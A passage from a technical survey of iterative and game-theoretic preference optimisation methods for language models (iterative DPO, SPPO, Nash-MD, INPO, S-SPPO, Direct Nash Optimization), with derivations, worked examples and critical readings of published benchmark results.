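| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% | |
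| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With the original labels, iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in the third round and took nearly three times as long. DP3O closed about half of the gap between iterative and offline DPO. The rest may come from fresh sampling, so both explanations are probably partly right.

Iterative DPO still beat offline DPO when 30% of labels were reversed, but at 45% it fell far behind and got worse with every round. At 45%, its reward model had learned from labels that were barely better than chance. The label errors were random, but a trained reward model repeats the same errors, and choosing the best and worst of eight responses probably selects for them.

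### The step in released models

Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, used a single round of this procedure. Its developers collected responses from the fine-tuned policy and a pool of other models, and GPT-4o rated them. For each prompt, the highest-rated response became the chosen one and a lower-rated response the rejected one. This mixture is consistent with the evidence that a policy can benefit from both its own responses and better ones from elsewhere. Pan and colleagues, who started their experiments from Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8B model, cite the Tülu 3 work when they warn that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

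For the later Olmo 3, the institute instead paired responses from a large and a small Qwen model, as in SmolLM 3. The developers assume that the larger model's answer is better, so they need neither samples from the policy nor a judge. This avoids a judge's biases in labelling but passes on the larger model's habits. The emphasis on contrast between the two responses conflicts with what Pan and colleagues found, which is that the quality of the chosen response mattered more. The Qwen pairs cannot settle the question, because using the larger model for the chosen response raises both its quality and the contrast.

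## Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO)

DPO's loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so iterative DPO treats every verdict as evidence about hidden scores. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on win rates instead. In each round, a judge compares the policy's responses to each prompt in pairs. Training makes a response more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons, and less likely if it wins fewer.

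### Preferences that no score can fit

Preferences are *intransitive* if, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can fit all three results, because the first two require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) and the third requires r(C) > r(A).

A cycle can arise even when every person is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people who rank three responses:

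| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

Models can form a cycle even if every response has a definite quality. In another example from the same work, one policy gives responses of quality 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. The higher-quality response always wins. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings. A cycle on a leaderboard therefore does not prove that the judge was inconsistent.

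### The preference game

Munos and colleagues treat preference training as a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the annotator picks a winner. A player's payoff is the win rate P(π beats π′), averaged over prompts and responses. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The rules are the same for both players, so a single policy can serve for both:

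π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all opponents π′, of P(π beats π′)

A policy wins half of its games against itself, so no opponent can beat π* more than half the time. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. In the cycle among the three people, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Any single response then wins against this policy with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2.

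Munos and colleagues argue that this solution suits a divided population better than maximising a score. Suppose 32% of people hold the first ranking in the table and 34% hold each of the other two. B then gets the highest fitted score, so a policy that only maximises the score always gives B. If the groups are instead 34%, 33% and 33%, the same policy always gives C. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C change only from 36%, 32% and 32% to 32%, 34% and 34%. A KL penalty would reduce this contrast by making the score-maximising policy shift more gradually between B and C.

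The argument is weaker when the cycle comes from a judge's mistakes. In the blue-sky example, the judge's verdicts formed a cycle among the plain account, the wavelength account and the false story about the sea. The equilibrium for these three responses gives the plain account and the sea story 46% of the time each and the wavelength account 8%, although the sea story had the lowest average win rate of the three.

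### From the update rule to the loss

SPPO approaches the equilibrium in rounds, using a rule that game theorists know as multiplicative weights:

πₜ₊₁(y|x) = πₜ(y|x) · exp(η · P(y beats πₜ | x)) / Z(x)

Here P(y beats πₜ | x) is the probability that response y beats a response sampled from the current policy, η is the step size, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that a policy gives three responses equally often and that A beats B with probability 0.8, A beats C with 0.6, and B beats C with 0.7. Each response ties with itself, at 0.5. With η = 1, one round looks like this:

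| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Against B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Against C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average win rate | 0.633 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| exp(win rate) | 1.884 | 1.595 | 1.492 |
| New probability | 0.379 | 0.321 | 0.300 |

A second round, with win rates recalculated against the new policy, gives 0.428, 0.303 and 0.270. A's share keeps growing towards 1 because A beats both others.

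As in DPO, nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a target for each response:

log(πₜ₊₁(y|x) / πₜ(y|x)) = η · P(y beats πₜ | x) − log Z(x)

DPO removes its own version of Z(x) by subtracting one response's equation from another's. Wu and colleagues instead replace log Z(x) with the constant η/2 and fit each response separately:

L = average of [ log(π(y|x) / πₜ(y|x)) − η · (P(y beats πₜ | x) − 1/2) ]²

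The SPPO loss squares the whole difference. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* prints the square on the win-rate term alone, and minimising that version would push the probability of every sampled response down without limit.

Fitting responses separately addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely. If training uses only one pair and the chosen response is certain to beat the rejected one, SPPO's targets are +η/2 for the chosen response and −η/2 for the rejected one. A fall in the chosen response's probability then increases the loss. IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, has the same weakness as DPO because it also fits only their difference.

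### The constant one half

Responses sampled from a policy have an average win rate of exactly 1/2 against that policy, so subtracting 1/2 leaves the probability of an average response unchanged. In the example with η = 1, log Z is 0.505. Replacing it with 0.5 would give probabilities of 0.381, 0.322 and 0.302, which add up to 1.005.

The approximation is much rougher for large steps, and Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000. They calculated log Z for two extreme cases, assuming many samples. If every preference between two responses is a coin toss, log Z approaches η/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, it approaches log((e^η − 1) / η). This second limit is about 0.54 when η is 1, but about 993 when η is 1,000, nearly twice the 500 that they subtracted. They chose one half partly because they expected human preferences to be inconsistent, and they suggested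 that developers could tune the constant.

The choice matters because training uses only the best and worst of several samples. Suppose these have win rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting 500 gives targets of +300 and −300, while subtracting 993 would give −193 and −793, so training would make even the best response less likely. But a target of +300 means multiplying a response's probability by e³⁰⁰, which is impossible unless that probability starts below e⁻³⁰⁰. Targets this large mainly set the direction and relative strength of each update, and the learning rate and length of training determine how far the policy moves.

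### The 2024 experiments

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, without using the dataset's responses. They split the prompts into three parts and ran one round of training on each. In each round, the policy generated five responses per prompt, PairRM compared them in pairs, and the researchers kept the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. They then estimated the win rate of each kept response against all five. For comparison, they ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO on Mistral, also with PairRM as the annotator.

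The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with average response length in characters in brackets. A GPT-4 Turbo model was the evaluator:

| Round | Mistral, SPPO | Mistral, iterative DPO | Mistral, iterative IPO | Llama 3, SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) | 17.1% (1,676) | 22.9% (1,899) |
| 1 | 24.8% (1,855) | 23.8% (1,723) | 23.8% (1,693) | 31.7% (1,962) |
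| 2 | 26.9% (2,019) | 24.2% (2,028) | 21.1% (2,660) | 35.2% (2,021) |
| 3 | 28.5% (2,163) | 22.3% (2,189) | 20.1% (2,760) | 38.8% (2,066) |

SPPO improved in every round, while DPO and IPO ended below their own best results. But its lead over DPO depends on the DPO implementation. The company Snorkel had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO on PairRM's labels, and that model scored 26.4%, only about 2 points below SPPO. Its responses were much longer, averaging 2,736 characters.

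Responses still grew longer under SPPO, by 29% for Mistral and 9% for Llama. Mistral's raw win rate rose from 14.7% to 31.0%, but the length correction removed part of that gain.

When PairRM itself compared the final models, one result reversed and IPO's model beat SPPO's. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO had exploited PairRM's bias toward long responses, which fits the length figures. They also used PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses from the final SPPO model, which raised its length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. PairRM could therefore still find responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred, which is some evidence that the policy had not yet learned all it could from PairRM.

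Precise win rates mattered little. In one test, the researchers estimated them from only the best and worst responses instead of all five. This caps a response's estimated win rate at 0.75, because half the estimate comes from comparing the response with itself, which counts as a tie. The final length-controlled win rate was 28.3%, almost the same as with all five, and the average response was shorter, at 1,961 characters. SPPO's advantage therefore seems unlikely to have come from handling cycles, since keeping only two of five responses discards most of the information about any cycle among them. Separate targets for the chosen and rejected responses are a more likely explanation, though Wu and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

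Tests of general ability gave mixed results for Mistral. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and WinoGrande tests common-sense reading:

| Test | Start | SPPO, round 1 | SPPO, round 2 | SPPO, round 3 | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 66.9 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K | 41.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 42.7 | 32.3 |
| MMLU | 59.2 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
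| WinoGrande | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Average of six tests | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 | 64.5 |

SPPO's scores on MMLU and WinoGrande fell in every round, and its average score fell in the third. These losses are small compared with DPO's drop of nearly 10 points on GSM8K. Llama's average rose in every round, from 68.4 to 70.3, mainly because its TruthfulQA score rose by more than 6 points. Its GSM8K score fell from 75.9 to 74.9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training towards PairRM's preferences may harm other abilities.

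### The annotator was PairRM

In these experiments, the preference labels came from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model trained on human preference data, rather than from a strong prompted judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* presents SPPO as an algorithm "given an LLM judge", which could easily mislead readers about the source of the labels.

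For each pair of responses, PairRM returns a score s for their difference in strength, which the logistic function converts into a preference probability, σ(s). These scores need not add up across pairs. A might lead B by 1 and B lead C by 1 without A leading C by 2, so PairRM can represent preference cycles, which a scalar reward model cannot.

One drawback of replacing PairRM with a strong prompted judge would be the higher cost. Comparing every pair of five responses in both orders takes twenty queries per prompt, so 60,000 prompts would need 1.2 million queries. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who later refined the method in *S-SPPO*, call this prohibitive for very large judges.

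Replacing PairRM with a strong judge would also change the labels. The judge would probably catch factual errors that PairRM misses, and its instructions could define what counts as a good answer. But SPPO needs probabilities, and a judge that reasons before giving a verdict seldom produces useful probabilities, so its win rates would come mostly from counting wins. The policy would also learn the judge's biases instead of PairRM's, including any favouritism towards related models. None of the SPPO results above tests whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

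### The proof and the last round

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the SPPO policies from all rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to store every round's policy and pick one at random for each prompt. In practice, developers keep only the last policy.

In the theorem, the remaining gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, provided that the step size shrinks at the same rate. The proof guarantees the average policy a win rate against any opponent π of at least

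(1 − e^(−η)) / (2η) − KL(π ‖ π₀) / (ηT)

where π₀ is the starting policy. For small η the first term is close to one half, as an equilibrium requires. For η = 1,000 it is 0.0005, so the guarantee is empty for the settings in the experiments. It also assumes that each round solves the update exactly, which no real training run does.

When preferences form a cycle, the last policy can be far from the equilibrium. Suppose the policy for the three responses that beat one another with probability 2/3 starts with A at 50% and B and C at 25% each. C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common response. If each update were exact and η were 1,000, the policy would give C almost every time after one round and B after the second and third. A would then beat the final policy two times in three. Actual training takes much smaller steps, but it still tends to shift towards whichever response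 beats the most common one. Munos and colleagues warn that ordinary self-play can circle the equilibrium this way, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) describes the lack of last-round convergence as a weakness of a large class of such algorithms.

A modified update can remove the problem in theory. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which uses recent results to anticipate the next round. They prove that its last policy converges quickly after an initial phase, if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition is demanding for a language model, because an equilibrium gives no probability to a response that loses to all the others.

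### How related methods change the game

Several methods from 2023 and 2024 are based on the same game. They differ in the opponent, in whether they penalise distance from the original reference policy, and in what the training step fits:

| Method | Opponent in each round | Reference penalty | What training uses | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Latest policy | No | Each response's win rate, as a target | Average of all rounds |
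| SPO | Latest policy | No | Win rate, as a reward | Average of all rounds |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of latest policy and reference | Yes | Preference probability, as a reward | Last round |
| Online IPO | Latest policy | Yes | A fixed gap between chosen and rejected | Equilibrium as the solution of the loss |
| INPO | Latest policy | Yes | A fixed gap between chosen and rejected | Last round |

SPO has a similar name to SPPO and solves the same game, but was developed separately. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that a single policy can solve the game by playing against itself, because the game is symmetric. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes more memory and is often unstable. SPO rewards each sample with the share of other samples it beats, then applies a standard reinforcement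 learning algorithm. They tested it on simulated control tasks, including one with deliberately cyclic preferences. SPO found the equilibrium on that task, while training with a reward model always settled on a single choice. This is direct evidence that cycles can matter, but the experiments did not use language models.

Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. Its policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy:

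opponent(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−β) · π₀(y)^β

If the current policy assigns two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference assigns 0.5 to each, and β is 0.25, the opponent assigns them about 0.84 and 0.16. Using this opponent, together with the penalty for moving away from the reference, reduces the cycling, and the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

In a text summarization test judged by PaLM 2 Large, the version with β = 0.125 beat pure self-play 59% of the time. A policy trained only against the starting model won 21% of its comparisons with self-play. Munos and colleagues intended the test as an illustration and did not tune each method. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is also hard, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, so developers have to approximate it.

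Online IPO samples responses from the policy itself instead of from Nash-MD's mixture. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that applying the IPO loss to these responses, once labelled, amounts to finding the equilibrium through self-play. A variant, IPO-MD, samples from the mixture.

INPO combines a reference penalty with a loss that needs no win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, train on pairs with the loss

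[ log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − (1 − ητ) · log(πₜ(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁻)) − ητ · log(π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)) − η/2 ]²

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, τ the strength of the penalty, and η the step size as in SPPO. When τ is zero, the loss asks only for a gap of η/2 relative to the latest policy. The normalising constant cancels, as in DPO, so INPO does not need SPPO's approximation. A tournament also reduces the labelling. Four pairs of responses compete, winners then meet winners and losers meet losers, and a final comparison checks the best against the worst. Eight responses need 11 comparisons, against 28 for all pairs.

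Zhang and colleagues compared the methods over three rounds, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model. The annotator was again a trained preference model, but with 8 billion parameters instead of PairRM's 0.4 billion:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6 |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2 |
| INPO without the reference penalty | 41.6% | 36.5 |
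| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8 |

SPPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard. INPO beat both methods by a wide margin, and its reference penalty contributed only about a point on each benchmark, so most of the gap must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors in estimated win rates limit SPPO's performance. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that rougher estimates made almost no difference, although the two studies used different annotators and starting models.

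When Zhang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry reward model instead of this preference model to label responses, INPO's AlpacaEval win rate fell to 37.6%. They see this as support for abandoning Bradley-Terry. However, the preference model was also more accurate on RewardBench, so better labels could explain the difference even if the preferences contained no cycles.

Later research has focused on faster convergence. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies the optimistic approach to INPO and improves the bound on the remaining gap from 1/√T to 1/T. Direct Nash Optimization, which appeared about the same time as SPPO, fits differences in win rate between responses.

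SPIN, a 2024 self-play method described by Wu and colleagues, does not require a judge. In every pair, it labels a human-written response as chosen and the policy's own response as rejected. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO and generates new responses for the next round. This avoids a judge's biases, but it assumes that the human response is always better. Once the policy writes as well as the human writers, the label is often wrong, and the method offers no way for the policy to write better than they do.

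### Overconfident labels on similar responses

Responses from one policy are often nearly identical, and an annotator that picks a confident winner between them creates a large training signal from almost nothing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that PairRM does this often, even when two responses have essentially the same meaning. Their method, S-SPPO, weakens such labels. A small text encoder with 23 million parameters measures the similarity S of the chosen and rejected responses, from 0 to 1, and the corrected win rate is

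P′ = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2)

If PairRM's win rate for a response is 0.9 and the similarity is 0.95, the corrected win rate is 0.52. With η = 1,000, SPPO's target falls from 400 to 20. A second new term in the loss pushes the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart to keep them distinguishable.

The experiments repeated those of 2024, with the same two starting models, prompts and annotator. These are the Llama-3-8B results by round. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, under the evaluator from the original SPPO experiments and under a newer GPT-4 Turbo configuration:

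| Benchmark | SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 | S-SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, original evaluator | 31.7%, 35.2%, 38.8% | 31.3%, 37.1%, 41.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, newer evaluator | 35.7%, 42.2%, 44.8% | 38.2%, 44.8%, 47.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |

S-SPPO scored 2 to 3 points higher than SPPO on AlpacaEval, and Mistral showed a similar gain under the original evaluator, from 28.5% to 30.8%. Switching evaluators changed the final SPPO model's score by 6 points, more than twice the difference between the two methods. Under the newer evaluator, training with only the label correction scored 46.2% and training with only the representation term scored 45.2%, so the label correction seems to account for more of the improvement. S-SPPO's responses were also longer than SPPO's, averaging 2,287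 characters for Llama.

SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell by 1.2 points, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe as a severe collapse. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points, so chance could account for the drop. Chen and Zhu's team also found that three rounds of SPPO raised Llama's GSM8K score from 76.4% to 78.2%, whereas Wu and colleagues had earlier found a fall of one point. The details of the test apparently affect the maths results more than the training method does.

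The correction depends on the encoder detecting differences that matter. Two solutions to a maths problem may differ by a single minus sign, and two programs by one condition, yet a general text encoder could represent them almost identically. S-SPPO would then nearly erase a correct and important label. It cannot reverse a label, because the formula only moves the win rate towards one half. For the same reason, it cannot repair a confident mistake about two responses that are different, such as a preference for the charming story about the sea.

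## Direct Nash Optimization with a strong model as annotator

SPPO's labels came from PairRM, a model far smaller than the policies it helped to train. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) targets the same equilibrium but uses a large prompted judge as the annotator. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo score a 7B policy's responses and added a response by GPT-4 Turbo to the candidates. The policy could therefore learn from GPT-4 Turbo's labels, its text, or both.

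### The exact update

Each round of DNO has the same target as a round of SPPO, with the step size η written as 1/β, so a larger β means a smaller step. DNO does not need SPPO's approximation of Z(x), because it fits the difference between two responses:

L = −average of [ p · log σ(d) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d)) ]

p = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

d = β · log(π(y₁|x) / πₜ(y₁|x)) − β · log(π(y₂|x) / πₜ(y₂|x))

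Here r(y) is the win rate of response y against the current policy. The loss is smallest when d equals the difference in win rates. In the earlier SPPO example, three responses started equally likely, and A and C had win rates of 0.633 and 0.400. With β = 1, DNO would make A about 1.26 (e^0.233) times as likely as C. This matches the exact update, which gave them probabilities of 0.379 and 0.300.

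Rosset and colleagues prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one at least half the time. The update maximises the win rate against the old policy minus β times the KL divergence from it. Leaving the policy unchanged would score exactly 0.5, so the best policy must score at least 0.5. Because the annotator's preferences determine the win rate, the proof offers no protection against a biased annotator. As with SPPO, only the average of the policies from all rounds is guaranteed to approach the equilibrium.

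### A round in practice

The practical algorithm is much closer to iterative DPO. Rosset and colleagues ran three rounds, each with these steps:

1. Take a new third of the UltraFeedback prompts.
2. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Add the teacher response, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote in advance.
4. Have GPT-4 Turbo score all six responses in one query.
5. Pair each response that scores at least 5 with every response that scores at least 2 points lower. A 1-point gap is enough if the policy wrote the better response.
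6. Add pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before.
7. Train for at most one epoch on the new pairs with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference.

The rubric scores responses from 0 to 6, adding a point for each level of quality. A response earns the first point if it looks like an answer, the fifth if it is entirely correct and well organised, and the sixth if it is also concise and expert.

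The DPO loss treats every label as certain, which means setting p to 1. But two win rates differ by at most 1, so p cannot exceed σ(1), or 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply the win rates and β by the same constant, which leaves the target policy unchanged. With a constant of 5, two responses with win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have a p of 0.98, which is close enough to 1. Win rates of 0.6 and 0.4 give only 0.73, so the algorithm discards close pairs. However, a 2-point gap on a rubric is only a rough substitute for a large gap in win rates.

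The rubric also gives each response a single score. This rules out cyclic preferences, which were the original reason for using a preference game. Any advantage over ordinary iterative DPO must therefore come from the annotator, the teacher responses and the choice of pairs.

### The 2024 results

The starting model was Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. GPT-4 Turbo was also the evaluator for these AlpacaEval 2.0 results:

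| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher responses | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1,420 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 |
| Teacher response always chosen | 16.2% | 16.1% | 1,922 |
| Only pairs that the teacher response wins | 21.6% | 19.2% | 1,795 |
| DNO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 |

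Copying the teacher's text added less than a point, while DNO added almost 12. This suggests the labels mattered far more than the text. But Sharma found that preference training added little or nothing when GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers as well as the labels.

The fine-tuning baseline may have been weak. Rosset and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for fine-tuning and ten times that for most of the other experiments. Training the starting model for two more epochs on its original fine-tuning data raised its length-controlled win rate to 15.9%, compared with 11.6% after four epochs on the teacher responses. Another possible explanation is that DNO sampled new responses in every round, whereas Sharma's pairs used responses sampled only once.

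Fresh sampling seemed to help. Rosset and colleagues pooled and shuffled the pairs from all three rounds, then trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, 4 points below DNO's. Tang and colleagues had found a similar drop from shuffling the pairs of an online run.

A larger run, with about ten times as many prompts and six rounds, reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.1%, a gain of 22 points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 26 points because it compares the final length-controlled win rate with the initial raw one. The model's score on MT-Bench barely changed, from 6.88 to 6.97 out of 10. In the smaller run, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

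### The 2026 re-implementation

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, November 2026) presents an independent version of Direct Nash Optimization. The experiments were run in 2024, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 as the policies. GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses and scored the candidates. It was also the evaluator and the opponent for the win rates below. In separate runs, a larger open-weight model from the policy's own family scored the candidates instead.

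The table gives length-controlled win rates, with average response length in characters in brackets. The second name in each heading is the annotator:

| Round | Llama 8B, GPT-4o | Llama 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7% (2,237) | 31.7% (2,237) | 6.8% (1,375) | 6.8% (1,375) |
| 1 | 39.0% (3,281) | 37.4% (2,763) | 9.9% (2,424) | 16.4% (8,264) |
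| 2 | 41.6% (3,626) | 40.0% (3,025) | 13.6% (5,365) | 14.3% (5,365) |
| 3 | 45.3% (3,786) | 40.1% (3,185) | 18.4% (7,506) | 16.3% (7,699) |

With GPT-4o as annotator, both policies improved in every round. Offline DPO on UltraFeedback's existing responses reached only 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO and online DPO on Llama, but both ended slightly below the starting model. They tuned only the learning rate for these two methods and drew no conclusions from the results.

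The open-weight annotators produced 62% of the GPT-4o run's gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. A developer can therefore do the scoring without a proprietary model, though measured quality improves less. But Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs. Only the labels changed if GPT-4o still wrote those responses, but if the open-weight annotator wrote them, the text changed too and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

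Mistral's responses grew to more than five times their original length, although the rubric reserves its top score for concise answers. About 5% of Llama's final responses ended at or near the limit of 4,096 tokens, some of them cut off mid-answer. Rosset and colleagues had seen a sudden jump as well. Their policy's average response went from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361 after the next. (Tsai and colleagues report exactly the same average length for both Mistral runs in the second round, which may be a copying error.)

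The annotator's standard may have shifted during training. For Llama, GPT-4o's average score for the policy's responses rose from 3.28 in the first round to 4.52 in the third, while its average for the teacher responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26. The prompts differed between rounds, so the later ones may have been harder. GPT-4o may also have given the teacher responses lower scores because it compared them with better responses, in which case its scores are not comparable across rounds.

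### Labels or teacher text

Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama with GPT-4o as annotator. Suppose the policy's five responses to a prompt score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher response scores 5. Their rule for choosing pairs is slightly stricter than the original and accepts a 1-point gap only when the policy's response beats the teacher's. It yields eight pairs: two in which the teacher response wins, one in which it loses, and five between the policy's own responses. The table shows how many pairs each variant would keep in this example, followed by its actual results against GPT-4o:

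| Variant | Pairs in the example | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Full method | 8 | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 5 | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher response always chosen | 5 | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher response wins | 2 | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
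| No reuse of earlier pairs | 8 | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without teacher responses, the policy could learn only from labels on its own text. Its length-controlled win rate rose 5.3 points over the starting model's, compared with 12.2 for the full method. Labels alone produced 43% of the full method's gain in length-controlled win rate and 86% of its gain in raw win rate.

Always choosing the teacher response keeps the teacher's text but ignores GPT-4o's scores. In the example, it would train the policy to prefer a response that scored 5 over its own response that scored 6. The length-controlled gain was 3.5 points, smaller than the gain from labels without any teacher text.

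Keeping only the pairs that the teacher response wins avoids such mistakes, but the policy's own responses are then never chosen. This variant gained 6.3 points, about half as much as the full method. Rosset and colleagues found the same order in 2024, with the full method best and the rule that always chooses the teacher response worst. Taken at face value, both sets of results favour comparing the policy's responses with the teacher's and letting either win.

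The last variant is harder to interpret because leaving out the earlier pairs removes both their labels and their teacher text. It started from a fine-tuned version of Llama, and a matching run that reused earlier pairs reached 44.9%, so reuse added about 10 points. Tsai and colleagues suggest that without the old pairs a policy returns to behaviours that earlier rounds had penalised. However, reuse also brings back teacher responses, which were chosen in 51% of new pairs in the first round of the main Llama run but only 28% in the third.

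All these conclusions depend on the length correction. The raw win rates of the five trained models range only from 38.6% to 42.0%, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Against the older GPT-4-0613, three of the four reduced variants had higher raw win rates than the full method.

Unusually, the length correction also raised the full method's win rate, from 41.8% to 43.9%, even though its model wrote the longest responses. This can happen if a model's longest answers tend to lose, perhaps because they ramble or stop mid-sentence. The regression then attributes those losses to length, the weakness that Dubois and colleagues had exploited with shortened responses. Some of the full method's apparent advantage may therefore come from the correction.

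### Number of samples and size of margin

Sampling more responses per prompt made no clear difference to the length-controlled win rate, which was 44.9% with one response, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. The run with one response used 6,733 pairs, about a tenth as many as the run with five.

That small run helps to separate the effect of the preference labels from the effect of the teacher's text. It used only one policy sample per prompt, so every pair compared the policy's response with the teacher's. The teacher won 4,025 of these pairs and the policy won 2,708. The policy therefore gained 13 points without any comparisons among its own responses. The variant that kept only the teacher's wins scored 7 points lower, even though it used five samples per prompt. The labels that prefer the policy's response to the teacher's seem to matter, and training the policy to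 imitate the teacher would not provide them.

The minimum margin had little effect either. Raising it from 1 to 5 points cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. With a batch size of 32, the smaller set provides only about 57 updates. The average score of the chosen responses hardly changed, at 5.8 to 6.0, while the average for rejected responses fell from 3.7 to 0.9.

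This agrees with another experiment by Pan and colleagues, who varied the gap between responses while keeping the chosen ones fixed. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7. If the same applies to DNO, the annotator helps most by finding good responses, and its exact scores for bad ones matter much less.

### Noise and the order of the candidates

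Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once. AlpacaEval's standard error for a raw win rate is up to 1.9 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 2.7. These errors account only for the choice of test prompts. Repeating the training could change the results further, by an amount nobody measured. Switching between two learning rates changed some win rates by 5 to 10 points.

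The full method's results varied considerably with the details of the setup. It scored 45.3% in the main experiment, 43.9% in the ablations and 37.7% in the test of margins, which used the same 2-point margin but separate code and a limit of 2,000 updates per round. This 7.6-point spread is about as large as the effect of removing a component. Results within each table are more comparable, but differences of a few points still mean little.

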